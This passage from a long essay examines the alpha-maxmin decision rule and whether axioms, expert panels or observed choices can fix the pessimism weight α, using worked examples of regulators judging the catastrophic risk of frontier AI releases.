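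This method needs a full probability distribution, and Golub thought climate science and economics had advanced far enough to supply a plausible one. Lohn's account suggests that no such distribution is available for AI risk. Golub's point about learning still applies, because Farber's calculation treats the decision as final. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it if new evidence is alarming, but it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded.

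Gordon Woo, a catastrophe specialist at Risk Management Solutions, welcomed the attempt to make lost benefits explicit. But in his comment in the Environmental Law Institute's *Environmental Law and Policy Annual Review* (2012), he called the guidance on choosing α "rather vague". He thought the principle added little to ordinary precaution on climate change, where the costs far exceed any benefits, and the tiny break-even in Farber's example supports him. Woo considered probabilistic models good enough to make α unnecessary for terrorism and finance, and he warned that applying the principle directly to finance could close major markets.

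He saw more use for it where both the gains and the losses could be large. He thought drug approval already works in a similar way. Regulators weigh the hope of better treatments against the fear of another drug like thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. Since thalidomide, they have become more pessimistic without making new drugs impossibly slow or expensive to develop. Woo did not estimate the α this implies. Drug regulators can adjust their caution after each mistake, but that is not a safe way to learn about a catastrophe that might be irreversible.

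### Where a frontier AI release falls

Farber's two cases differ mainly in the size of the possible gain relative to the possible loss. If the risky option could bring a gain G or a loss L compared with the safe one, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss when

break-even α = G / (G + L)

| Risky option | Possible gain | Possible loss | Break-even α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing about climate change, with Farber's figure | $1 trillion | $1,000 trillion | 0.001 |
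| Doing nothing about climate change, corrected | $1 trillion | $10,000 trillion | 0.0001 |
| Allowing nanotechnology, from the slides | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.5 |

The worst case of a frontier AI release could be as bad as Farber's climate catastrophe, while its possible benefits and the lack of reliable probabilities are more like those of nanotechnology. Woo's comment discusses experiments that engineer more dangerous forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus, which may be a closer parallel. These experiments could yield valuable knowledge but also lead to a deadly accidental or malicious release, and a ban would be hard to enforce internationally. Woo thought the principle could help with such decisions but gave no figures.

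Farber argued in 2022 that an extremely beneficial best case calls for a fairly neutral attitude to uncertainty unless α is very high. Under his method, this holds only if the gain is large relative to the loss. For the break-even α to be 0.9, the gain must be nine times the loss, and it is hard to say what gain would be nine times as large as the end of civilisation.

This ratio is uncertain for AI. The tolerable extinction risks from Growiec and Prettner's model also compare the gain with the gain plus the loss, and they range from about 0.45, close to the nanotechnology figure, to 0.00001, below even the corrected climate figure. Which of Farber's cases AI resembles therefore depends partly on how much a much richer future would be worth, which is disputed.

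The break-even weight also depends on whether the worst case is a catastrophe or only a high probability of one. For a release that would gain 1 unit or lose 99, which corresponds to a 1% limit, Farber's method treats the catastrophe itself as the worst case and gives a break-even of 0.01. Alpha-maxmin gave 0.18 for the probability range of 0.1% to 5%. A reviewer with α = 0.1 would therefore reject the release under Farber's method and approve it under alpha-maxmin, so neither of Farber's break-evens can serve as a benchmark for AI until the reviewer has decided what the worst case is.

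## Can the weight be separated from the range of estimates?

Farber presented α as a measure of optimism, while Golub treated it as a probability. These readings require different kinds of evidence. Under either one, it is hard to tell from a regulator's decisions how much of its caution comes from α and how much from its credible range.

### Attitude or belief

The most common reading is that α measures a decision maker's attitude to ambiguity. Denœux's *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2019) calls α the pessimism index and uses it to describe how a decision maker responds to missing information. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) equates α = 1 with ambiguity aversion and α = 0 with "ambiguity proneness". On this reading, α describes how the decision maker feels about what the evidence leaves open, which is represented by the credible range.

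Xia (2020), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, describes the rule as a game between two selves. A hopeful self picks the credible distribution that makes an action look best, a fearful self picks the one that makes it look worst, and the decision maker evaluates the action with a mixture of the two, where α is the weight on the fearful self's choice. (Xia's formula for the game puts α on the hopeful self's choice, which must be a slip, because the result would not match the alpha-maxmin score.) The game makes the rule easier to understand but does not justify any particular value of α.

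In a third reading, α is a belief about how the uncertainty will resolve. Strat (1989), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, imagined a carnival wheel with ten equal sectors. Four show $1, two show $5, two show $10, one shows $20, and a cover hides the last. A spin is worth $5.50 on average if the hidden sector shows $1, and $7.40 if it shows $20. Strat let ρ be the probability that the hidden amount is the one the player would have chosen, and assumed that otherwise the carnival operator chose it. A spin is then worth 5.50 + 1.90ρ dollars on average.

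This is alpha-maxmin with α = 1 − ρ, so α is the probability that the unknown part of the problem turns out as badly as possible. At a price of $6, the player should spin only if α is below about 0.74. Strat thought it wise to assume the worst here, because the operator may have covered the sector deliberately.

If α is a belief about AI, evidence could show it to be wrong, and forecasters are the natural people to ask for it. In the wheel example, a player who assumed α = 1 and later found that half of all such wheels hid $20 would have made a factual mistake. If α is an attitude, it is a value judgement, and expertise about AI gives nobody special authority over it. It could still be unwise or different from the public's attitude, but uncovering more wheels could not prove it false.

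Beliefs should also change with evidence. Suppose a regulator thinks a low and a high estimate of AI risk are equally likely to be right, so that α is 0.5. If something then happens that was four times as likely under the high estimate as under the low one, Bayes' rule raises α to 0.8. A regulator whose α is an attitude has no such reason to change it, although the evidence may change the range of estimates.

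Strat's reading fits a carnival better than most AI risks, because an operator can set the hidden sector against the player, while the danger from an AI system does not depend on which side of a bet a regulator takes. Suppose the credible range is 5% to 15%, and a regulator is 75% confident in the high estimate and 25% confident in the low one. The regulator's probability of catastrophe is 12.5% for every purpose. Alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75 also uses 12.5% to judge a deployment, but it uses 7.5% to judge something that pays off only in a catastrophe, such as an emergency shelter, because the low estimate is then the unfavourable one. The regulator could believe both figures only if it thought the danger depended on which side of the bet it took.

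Deliberate misuse is closer to the carnival example, because attackers can study a system's defences and look for the weakest point. Strat allowed a different probability for each source of ignorance, so an analyst could use a higher α for attackers' behaviour than for accidents. The reviewer would then have to justify several weights instead of one.

Denœux also describes a proposal to calculate α from the amount of ambiguity, so that decision makers become more cautious as the evidence gets vaguer. When the only question is whether a catastrophe will happen, the proposed measure of ambiguity equals the width of the credible range. For the hypothetical release with a range of 0.1% to 5%, α would be 0.049 and the weighted estimate only 0.34%. Credible ranges for rare catastrophes are narrow in absolute terms, so this method would make regulators strongly optimistic about those events. Denœux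 considers the proposal weakly justified.

### Different weights, identical choices

Economists who treat α as an attitude usually treat the set of priors as a separate description of how much ambiguity the person perceives. Siniscalchi (2005), in *A Behavioral Characterization of Plausible Priors*, showed that a person's choices may not be enough to separate α from the set of priors.

The example uses another of Ellsberg's urns, with 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue". Someone with α = 1 who puts the chance of green between 1/6 and 1/2 would choose this way, because they value the bet on green at only 1/6 of the prize and the bet on red at 1/3. Someone with α = 3/4 who takes every possible mix seriously puts the chance of green between 0 and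 2/3, and also values that bet at 1/6. The two agree about every bet on the urn, and every α from 3/4 to 1 has a set of priors that produces the same choices.

Frick and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Their result uses an operation called the γ-expansion, which widens a set of priors P. Take any two distributions ν and ν′ in P, and a number γ of at least 1, and form

γν + (1 − γ)ν′

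If ν and ν′ are distributions in P and γ is above 1, the combination γν + (1 − γ)ν′ lies beyond ν on the side away from ν′. The γ-expansion of P is the set of all such combinations, and it exists only if none of them contains a negative probability. It widens the range of a single event's probability by moving each end outwards by (γ − 1) times the original width.

Now take two decision makers with the same utilities and with weights α₁ and α₂, both above one half, where α₁ is the smaller. Provided that neither set of priors is a single distribution, they make the same choices in every situation exactly when the first one's set is the γ-expansion of the second one's, with

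γ = (α₁ + α₂ − 1) / (2α₁ − 1)

Among weights above one half, the one closer to one half therefore goes with the wider set. A matching formula gives the same result for weights below one half.

Suppose Regulator A takes estimates of catastrophe from 5% to 15% seriously and looks only at the worst, while Regulator B has a pessimism weight of 0.75. The formula gives γ = 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. A's range is 10 percentage points wide, so each end moves outwards by (γ − 1) × 10 = 5 points. B therefore makes the same choices as A if B's range is 0% to 20%.

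| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Credible range | 5% to 15% | 0% to 20% |
| Pessimism weight | 1 | 0.75 |
| Probability used to judge a deployment | 15% | 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 0% = 15% |
| Probability used to judge an option that pays only in a catastrophe | 5% | 0.75 × 0% + 0.25 × 20% = 5% |

The last row is needed because it is much easier to find regulators who agree about deployments alone. A regulator with α = 0.5 and a range of 5% to 25% would also use 15% to judge a deployment, but would use 15% for the emergency shelter as well, where A and B use 5%.

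For a single event, the probabilities used for a deployment and for the opposite bet depend only on the midpoint of the range and its width multiplied by 2α − 1. The first is the midpoint plus half of that product, and the second is the midpoint minus half of it. A and B share a midpoint of 10% and a product of 10 points. A regulator with α = 0.9 and a range of 3.75% to 16.25% would have the same midpoint and product. No weight below 0.75 can match them, because the range would have to extend below zero. Siniscalchi's general proof has a similar restriction. It guarantees alternative descriptions of a worst-case decision maker when every credible distribution gives every outcome some minimum positive probability.

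Choices reveal whether the weight α is above or below one half. Regulator A values a bet on catastrophe at 5% of the prize and a bet against it at 85%, which add up to 90%. If the probability were known, they would add up to 100%. The shortfall of 10 points equals the width of the range multiplied by 2α − 1, so α is above one half when the sum is less than 100% and below one half when it is more. Beyond that, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) still describes the weight and the set of priors as impossible to identify separately in the basic model. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using facts about an urn to fix the range, but nobody can do that for AI catastrophe.

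### A stated weight needs a stated range

Regulator B sounds more moderate than Regulator A, but under the same limit they would approve and reject the same deployments. Two regulators who announce the same weight can reach different decisions. With α = 0.75, a range of 5% to 15% gives a weighted estimate of 12.5%, and a range of 0% to 20% gives 15%. Under a limit of 13%, the regulator with the first range would approve the deployment and the other would reject it.

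Regulators could therefore easily get around a law that fixed α but not the range. If a legislature thought Regulator A too cautious and ordered it to lower its weight to 0.75, A could start taking estimates from 0% to 20% seriously and make the same decisions as before. The benchmark values that Farber wanted from a central office would need an accompanying rule for setting the range.

The break-even α also depends on the range of estimates. With a limit of 13%, it is 0.8 for A's range and 0.65 for B's. Both regulators reject the deployment because each has a weight above its own break-even. But an observer who compared B's weight of 0.75 with the break-even of 0.8 for A's range would wrongly expect B to approve.

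The widest published ranges leave less room for redescribing a worst-case reviewer as a milder one. A milder reviewer would need a wider range to reach the same judgments, and the range of 0.1% to 25% from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues already almost touches zero. No one with a much lower weight can therefore match a reviewer with α = 1 on that range. Redescribing a milder reviewer as a worst-case one is easier. A reviewer with α = 0.75 on this range puts the risk at 18.8% when judging a deployment and at 6.3% when judging the opposite bet. A reviewer with α = 1 who dismissed every estimate outside 6.3% to 18.8% would do the same. Their decisions therefore can't show whether a reviewer takes both camps seriously and is fairly cautious, or has rejected the median view in both camps and is as cautious as the rule allows.

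### New evidence can separate matching policies

Frick and colleagues showed that even if A and B always agree before new evidence arrives, it matters afterward which description fits a given regulator. A common way to revise a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. In their example, two decision makers who agree about everything beforehand learn the same fact, revise their sets this way, and then disagree.

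A hypothetical safety test has the same effect on the two regulators. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of passing the test if it would cause a catastrophe and a 90% chance if it would not. The table shows the results if each regulator keeps its weight unchanged.

| | Regulator A (α = 1) | Regulator B (α = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Range before the test | 5% to 15% | 0% to 20% |
| Weighted estimate before the test | 15% | 15% |
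| Range after a pass | 0.58% to 1.92% | 0% to 2.70% |
| Weighted estimate after a pass | 1.92% | 2.03% |
| Range after a failure | 32% to 61% | 0% to 69% |
| Weighted estimate after a failure | 61% | 52% |

Under a limit of 2%, A would approve a system that passed the test and B would reject it. If the system failed, A would be more alarmed than B. Bayes' rule does not stretch or shrink all parts of a range equally, so B's wider range no longer exactly offsets its milder weight. A company trying to predict how a regulator will respond to test results would need to know the regulator's range as well as its past decisions.

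### Recording what is uncontroversial

Siniscalchi's own remedy was to define the priors by behaviour. A prior is "plausible" if, within some group of options, the person chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser with that prior would, and no other prior fits those choices. For both A and B, the plausible probabilities of catastrophe are 15%, which they use for options that lose from a catastrophe, and 5%, which they use for options that gain from one. This summarises their shared policy well and does not depend on which formula an analyst prefers, but it does not show that B takes 0% and 20% seriously.

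Frick and colleagues instead add a second source of information. They build on work by Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2010) distinguishes two kinds of preference. A preference is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong. In the 2010 model, one option is objectively at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set.

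The objective ranking covers only uncontroversial comparisons, so it usually has gaps. A person who has to choose anyway needs a complete ranking. In what Frick and colleagues call objectively founded α-MEU, alpha-maxmin provides this complete ranking, using the same set of priors as the objective ranking.

The two regulators show how this identifies both parts. Each compares the deployment with alternatives that have the same benefits but a known risk of catastrophe. Regulator A finds the deployment uncontroversially better than an alternative with a 16% risk and worse than one with a 4% risk. For risks between 5% and 15%, A has no uncontroversial answer. B has none for risks between 0% and 20%. Each regulator's credible range is the gap in its objective ranking.

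When each regulator is then forced to choose, both treat the deployment as equivalent to a known risk of 15%. Substituting 15% for the limit in the break-even formula gives α = 10/10 = 1 for A and α = 15/20 = 0.75 for B. Frick and colleagues prove that the two rankings together determine both the set of priors and the weight, unless the set contains only one distribution. Uncontroversial comparisons between bets with two outcomes are enough to find α.

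The theorem relies on security-potential dominance, the condition that if one option's worst and best cases in the credible range are both at least as good as another's, the decision maker must rank it at least as high. This condition is compatible with every α from 0 to 1. Gilboa and colleagues had imposed a stronger condition, under which a decision maker prefers a certain outcome unless the uncertain option is uncontroversially at least as good. That condition requires α to be 1. So if the outcome of holding a system back is known, a regulator who blocks every release that is not uncontroversially better has chosen the most pessimistic weight, perhaps without discussing α.

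Identifying both the weight and the range also lets us meaningfully compare the weights of people with different ranges. A is more pessimistic than B even though their policies match, because B perceives more ambiguity and reacts to it less strongly. Identification also settles which set of priors to revise when evidence arrives. The theory allows the weight to change then too, for instance after a surprising result, so a regulator need not keep its current α.

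### Could an institution supply this ranking?

Frick and colleagues mention charging individuals a small fee for the option to revise a choice later. Someone who declines to pay presumably feels confident about the choice. A regulator might imitate this by recording which releases it would decide on today and which it would pay to postpone. But the record would be hard to interpret, because the regulator might decide a doubtful case today simply to avoid an expensive delay.

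A panel of experts is a more natural source. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes how to treat a society as one decision maker whose set of priors contains every member's probabilities and all mixtures of them. A comparison is then uncontroversial when all members agree on it. If a panel consisted of the median sceptic and the median concerned participant from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, its range after eight weeks of discussion would be 0.12% to 20%.

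A single credible dissenter can set the top of the range. Adding one member with an estimate of 60% would triple the top, and a member who wanted to block a release could exaggerate. The panel could require members to defend their estimates against criticism and drop those they can't defend, which is closer to the idea of convincing others. But a majority could then exclude a dissenter who turned out to be right.

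The theory also assumes that gaps in the objective ranking come only from uncertainty about probabilities. Experts who agree about the risk but value AI's benefits differently would also fail to agree on whether to release a system, and an analyst might mistake their disagreement for a wider range of risk estimates. Asking the panel to compare only different chances of the same catastrophe would avoid this.

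A panel could report the range and leave the final choice to an official. This would keep the factual question with experts and the value judgement with someone who answers to the public. But observers can infer the right α from the official's choices only if the official accepts the panel's range. Suppose the panel reports 0% to 20%, but the official privately trusts only estimates from 5% to 15% and looks at the worst of them. The official treats the release as having a known risk of 15%, and observers calculate an α of 0.75 when the true value is 1. If the system then passed the safety test described above, observers would expect the official to reject it under a 2% limit, but the official would approve it.

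## Do the axioms of decision theory single out a value?

An axiom in decision theory is a condition that a reasonable person's preferences ought to meet. Transitivity, for example, says that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, should like A at least as much as C. To justify a decision rule, a theorist lists several axioms and proves that anyone whose preferences meet them all must choose as the rule prescribes. A critic of the rule then has to reject at least one axiom.

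Axioms can justify the form of a rule without fixing the numbers in it. Savage's axioms imply that a person chooses as if they had a probability for every event, but two people can satisfy them with completely different probabilities. Similarly, most axiom systems for alpha-maxmin allow a wide range of values of α. A few stronger conditions do fix α, but at different values, and each has a drawback that a safety reviewer might not accept.

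### Why only the extremes count

Hurwicz was less interested in his weighted average than in the whole class of rules that consider only an option's worst and best outcomes. In *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a simplified version of the 1951 argument. It concerns a person who can list the possible states of the world but knows nothing about how likely they are. There are four axioms:

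- Preferences are transitive, and every option is at least as good as itself.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall, and one that is better in every state is better overall.
- Only the utilities matter, so swapping the states in which they occur makes no difference.
- If neither of two options distinguishes between two states, merging those states doesn't change how the options compare.

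An example with three states shows why the middle outcomes don't matter. Let (1, 0, 0) be an option with a utility of 1 in the first state and 0 in the other two. Both this option and (0, 1, 1) have the same utility in the second state as in the third, so the person can merge those states, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1). These differ only in which state is which, so they are equally good, and so are the original options. Swapping states also makes (0, 0, 1) as good as (1, 0, 0), and therefore as good as (0, 1, 1). By dominance, any option (0, n, 1) with n between 0 and 1 is at least as good as (0, 0, 1) and no better than (0, 1, 1), so it must be equally good.

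The argument does not produce a fixed α, because it also allows rules whose weights change with the worst and best outcomes, or with the difference or ratio between them. The mathematician John Milnor closed this gap in *Games Against Nature*, an axiomatic study of several rules that he first circulated as a research memorandum in 1951. The version published in 1954 characterised the weighted average.

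The main additions are continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference, and linearity, which means that changing the zero point or the unit of utility does not change the ranking. Suppose a person considers an option with a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 1 as good as getting 0.3 for certain. By linearity, an option that ranges from 20 to 120 is then worth 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50. This is the Hurwicz criterion with α = 0.7. The 0.3 came from the person's own judgment, and the axioms would equally allow 0.9 or 0.01.

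Arrow and Hurwicz's *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977, first appeared in 1972) does not assume a fixed list of states. Its axioms again imply that only the worst and best consequences matter. One axiom says that deleting a duplicate state should not change which options are best. Averaging over the states violates this axiom, as an example from Denœux shows. One stock pays 49, 70 or 2 in three economic scenarios, and another pays 22, 76 or 25. The second has the higher average, 41 against 40.3. If an investor splits the first scenario in two according to whether there is life on Mars, the first stock has the higher average, 42.5 against 36.25.

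Denœux regards the result as a strong argument for the Hurwicz criterion, but it supports every rule that uses only the best and worst outcomes. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, derive the same class of rules from two axioms that don't mention states. Other conditions exclude any fixed α. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, concluded that rational criteria must sometimes treat options A and B as equally good, and B and C as equally good, but not A and C. A rule that gives each option a single score, as a fixed α does, can't allow this, because if A and C both score the same as B, they score the same as each other.

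All of these results concern complete ignorance. A reviewer with a credible range can apply them by treating each credible estimate as a state of the world, but the third axiom then means that no estimate is more plausible than any other. A reviewer who takes 25% seriously but thinks 1% is more likely to be right violates the axiom. For that reviewer, the axioms give no reason to use only the two ends of the range.

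### A derivation for intervals

Urenda and Kreinovich, in *Economic Decision Making under Interval Uncertainty*, start from prices instead of states. An investor knows only that a gain lies between a low and a high figure, and has to put a price on it. The price must lie between the two figures, not fall when either rises, and be additive, so that the price of two investments together is the sum of their separate prices.

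An interval from 20 to 120 is a certain 20 plus an interval from 0 to 100. Additivity and the ban on falling prices make every interval that starts at 0 worth the same share of its upper end. That share is 1 − α in the convention used here (Urenda and Kreinovich put α on the best case). The three requirements don't determine the share, so the result holds for "some α" between 0 and 1.

Additivity is questionable when one gain might offset another. Urenda and Kreinovich show that if the relation between two gains is completely unknown, applying the rule to every possible relation and then again to the resulting prices gives the same total as adding the prices. But sometimes the relation is known, as with Regulator A's bets on and against a catastrophe. One of the two bets is certain to pay, yet A's values for them added up to only 90% of the prize.

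### The finding that α must be 0 or 1

In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (2002), an early version of a paper published in 2004, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to recover both the set of priors and the attitude to ambiguity from a person's choices. They kept all the axioms behind Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule except the preference for hedging, that is, for mixtures that reduce exposure to ambiguity.

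Their method identifies preferences that hedging cannot reverse. A person unambiguously prefers one option to another if the preference holds when both are mixed with any third option, in any proportion. In an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow, a preference for betting on red over blue often fails this test. If each bet is mixed equally with a bet on yellow, many people switch to preferring the blue and yellow mixture, because it has a known one-in-three chance of winning. The unambiguous preferences define a set of priors.

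Given this set, each option has its own pessimism weight between 0 and 1, which can differ across options. To get a single α, the authors added the condition that options are equally good if they have the same range of unambiguous certain equivalents. Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2009) found in *The α-MEU model* that, with finitely many states, alpha-maxmin preferences meet these axioms only if α is 0 or 1. They also gave an example in which the axioms can hold when the states fill a continuous interval.

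The two regulators from the previous section illustrate this finding. A method that observes only their matching choices recovers A's range of 5% to 15% for both, and relative to that range B's weight is 1 instead of 0.75. *Ambiguity sensitive preferences in Ellsberg Frameworks* (Ravanelli and Svindland, 2017) proves that whenever there are only two ambiguous states, any α above one half is equivalent to worst-case choice over a narrower set, and any α below one half to best-case choice.

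The finding therefore depends on how the theory defines the set of priors. It gives a regulator no reason to choose an extreme α, because a safety review would normally take its range from published estimates rather than infer it from its own decisions. The axioms of Frick and colleagues obtain the set from a separate ranking of uncontroversial comparisons, and they allow every α. Their dominance condition uses both the worst and the best credible cases. A stronger condition that uses only the worst case forces α to be 1, and one that uses only the best case forces it to be 0.

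### Axioms that take α as given

Before 2021, nobody had characterised alpha-maxmin for a general set of priors from a person's choices alone. Hartmann (2021), in *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, did so by writing α into the axioms, so each value of α except one half has its own set of axioms.

The first axiom concerns complementary options, whose equal mixture has the same utility in every state. If one of them improves in some state, the other must get worse there. When the pessimism weight α is above one half, the axiom requires that the value the person puts on either change be at most α/(1 − α) times the value they put on the other.

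For example, both regulators value the right to receive $100 in a catastrophe at $5, and would need $15 to accept a duty to pay $100 in a catastrophe. The ratio is 3, so the axiom holds for any α of at least 0.75 and fails for weights between 0.5 and 0.75. A second axiom allows some violations of the preference for hedging and becomes stricter as α rises, but the regulators satisfy it for every α up to 1. Their choices therefore fit the axioms for every α from 0.75 to 1, so more than one weight is still possible, as before.

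An analyst using Hartmann's axioms therefore has to propose an α and test whether someone's choices fit it. Hartmann also considered an axiom requiring only that some suitable α exists, but found this less compelling because it is hard to test and no longer gives a unique representation. The proof excludes α = 1/2 because it recovers a worst-case decision maker from an alpha-maxmin one by dividing by 2α − 1, which is zero at that value.

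### The case for one half

If there is no reason to favour either extreme, equal weights seem natural. The argument can be made exact by requiring that the values of a position and its exact opposite cancel out. Under alpha-maxmin, with a worst expected utility of m and a best of M, they add up to

(1 − 2α) × (M − m)

This is zero only if α is one half or there is no ambiguity. Equal weights also remove an oddity in the earlier calculation of added risk, where a reviewer with a higher α rejected whichever action they described as the change. Someone who finds this consistency essential has an argument for setting α to one half.

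But Ravanelli and Svindland prove that if catastrophe and no catastrophe are the only ambiguous states, α = 0.5 turns alpha-maxmin into ordinary expected utility with a single probability. That probability is the midpoint of the range, or 12.55% for a range of 0.1% to 25%. Ambiguity would then make no difference, which defeats the purpose of using the rule. Someone who wanted a single probability could choose a better one, since the midpoint is over 100 times the low estimate and doesn't depend on the evidence for either end. It is also equally far from both ends only if risk is measured in percentage points instead of multiples.

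With more than two ambiguous states, equal weights no longer remove the effect of ambiguity. If an urn holds balls of three colours in completely unknown proportions, a bet on any one colour has a worst expected utility of 0 and a best of 1, so it is worth 0.5 at α = 0.5. The values of the three bets add up to 1.5, although exactly one of them will pay 1. In the market that Ravanelli and Svindland study, investors who consider every distribution over l ambiguous states possible seek out ambiguity whenever α is below (l − 1)/l. This threshold is two thirds for three states and three quarters for four, so a weight of 0.5, which seems neutral for two scenarios, is optimistic for three.

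### A weight that depends on ignorance

One can also calculate α from how little is known. In the proposal Denœux describes, α for a single event equals the width of the credible range. As the previous section showed, this rule makes reviewers very optimistic about rare catastrophes. For the wider range of 0.1% to 25%, α is 0.249 and the weighted estimate is 6.3%.

At the other extreme, the proposal treats a lack of evidence almost as proof of danger. Lohn's second expert has shares of 0.001 for catastrophe, 0.003 against it and 0.996 for ignorance. These give a range of 0.1% to 99.7%, so α is 0.996 and the weighted estimate is 99.3%, compared with the expert's own single figure of 25%.

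The proposal can also violate dominance. For a range of 0.01% to 95%, α is about 0.95 and the weighted estimate is about 90%. If the most optimistic analyst becomes more worried and raises the lowest estimate to 10%, α falls to 0.85 and the weighted estimate falls to about 82%, so the analyst's greater worry makes the release look safer. This can happen for any range wider than 50 percentage points. A different formula might avoid the problem, but its author would still have to justify how much pessimism it assigns to each amount of ignorance.

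### Estimates between the extremes

Suppose three equally credible models put the risk of a release at 0.1%, 5% and 25%, and a monitoring system would cut the middle figure to 1% without affecting the others. A reviewer using alpha-maxmin would be indifferent to the system at any α, even if it were free, because the worst and best cases are unchanged.

This violates strong dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, showed that the problem has no easy solution. The earlier three-state argument made (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) equally good, although the second strongly dominates the first. Something in the argument has to go. Gustafsson proved that no rule can satisfy all of the following:

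- transitivity
- strong dominance
- indifference to swapping two states when neither is more probable
- indifference to splitting a state into duplicates
- the requirement that adding an option does not change how two others compare

The Hurwicz rule violates strong dominance, and averaging violates indifference to splitting states. Gustafsson argues for dropping indifference to splitting, since every plausible rule is sensitive to how people divide up the states.

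Pettigrew takes the same side in *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*. The generalised rule ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and gives each position in the ranking its own weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If every weight is above zero, the rule satisfies strong dominance. The same idea can be applied to ten ranked risk estimates:

| Weights on the ten ranked estimates | Nine at 0.1%, one at 25% | One at 0.1%, nine at 25% |
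|---|---|---|
| Half on the highest, half on the lowest (alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5) | 12.55% | 12.55% |
| One tenth on each | 2.59% | 22.51% |
| Half on the highest, the rest spread evenly | 12.55% | 23.62% |

Alpha-maxmin assigns the same value to the two groups of analysts, while the other rules can assign them different values. But the other rules require the reviewer to choose nine numbers instead of one, since the ten weights must add up to 1. For the 22 people in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the reviewer would have to choose 21. Pettigrew's axioms are compatible with all of these choices.

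One method that Denœux reviews reduces the choice to a single number again. The decision maker picks a degree of optimism from 0 to 1, and the method finds the most even set of weights with that degree. For three outcomes and an optimism of 0.2, the best outcome gets about 8% of the weight, the middle one 24% and the worst 68%. An optimism of 0.5 gives equal weights and a result of 2.59% for the first group in the table, compared with 12.55% under alpha-maxmin, and either could be considered the neutral choice.

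A defender of alpha-maxmin can reply that counting estimates can mislead, because nine analysts who give low figures may all rely on the same argument. A generalised rule would count that argument nine times, while alpha-maxmin would ignore the duplicates. This reply is much weaker when the analysts have reached similar figures from independent evidence. A reviewer who can tell whether the estimates are independent has information about plausibility, and could use it to narrow the range or to form a probability.

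### The objection from hedging

Alpha-maxmin can also rank a sensible compromise below a gamble. Suppose an attacker will use one of three routes, and a safety team has no idea which. Spending the whole budget on defending one route prevents all the harm if the attacker chooses that route and none otherwise, so this plan is worth 1 − α. Dividing the budget equally prevents a third of the harm for certain. At α = 0.6, the concentrated plan is worth 0.4 and the equal split about 0.33, so a team that puts most of its weight on the worst case would still spend everything on one route. The team would prefer the equal split only if α were above two thirds, or above 0.9 if there were ten routes.

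The axiom that rules this out is that a mixture of two equally good options should be at least as good as either. Together with the other standard axioms, it forces α to be 1. Dean and Ortoleva's *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* extends the preference for hedging to lotteries with known odds and also arrives at the worst-case treatment of ambiguity. A reviewer who thinks hedging is always reasonable therefore has an argument for the most pessimistic weight.

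An offer described by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows the problem with accepting it. The person loses a penny if a bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain letters on it in green ink, and otherwise gains a million pounds. With α = 1 and no limits on the credible probabilities, the person must refuse. A defender could say that a probability near 1 for the tetrahedron isn't credible, but then the person avoids refusing because of the choice of range, when otherwise it would take a lower α.

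Other theorists deny that a rational person must like hedging. Ghirardato and colleagues note that some people prefer to speculate on ambiguity, and their axioms allow both attitudes. Hartmann's second axiom is a compromise that lets a person dislike hedging between two options if they like hedging between the complementary options enough. In the three-colour urn at α = 0.6, splitting a bet between two colours cuts its value from 0.4 to 0.2, while splitting a bet against those two colours raises its value from 0.4 to 0.7, which exactly meets the axiom's requirement for that α. This may not reassure the safety team, because it has to choose among options of the first kind.

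### Where the axioms stop

More recent work does not fix the value of α either. *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion* (2019) extends the approach to a wider class of preferences by adding one parameter, α, which a person's choices identify but the axioms do not fix. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) starts with a person who ranks one option above another only if it is better in both the worst and the best case. If the person must rank every pair of options, standard conditions lead to alpha-maxmin with a single α. In the general version, the worst and best cases can come from different sets of probabilities.

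Bardier and colleagues start from a ranking that compares a release only with known risks outside the credible range. Every α gives the same verdict in those comparisons, so the axioms decide no case in which the choice of α matters.

The axioms thus give a reviewer good reason to use a weighted average of the lowest and highest credible estimates, if the reviewer cannot rank the estimates by plausibility and is willing to ignore everything between the extremes. They give no comparable support to any particular value of α, because the conditions that select 0, one half or 1 already assume the attitude to ambiguity that α is supposed to measure. Theorists who apply the rule usually treat α as an input. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, from November 2026, introduces it with the words "Fix some α".

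## Can people's observed choices supply a value?

If α is an attitude, economists can try to measure it from the bets people make. Average estimates range from about 0.5 to 0.7 for bets that can win money, and a large American survey found an α of 0.46 for losses. These estimates depend on what the experimenter assumes about the range of probabilities each person takes seriously. A regulator who wants to use them also needs a reason to be as cautious as the people in the experiments.

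### How an experiment estimates α

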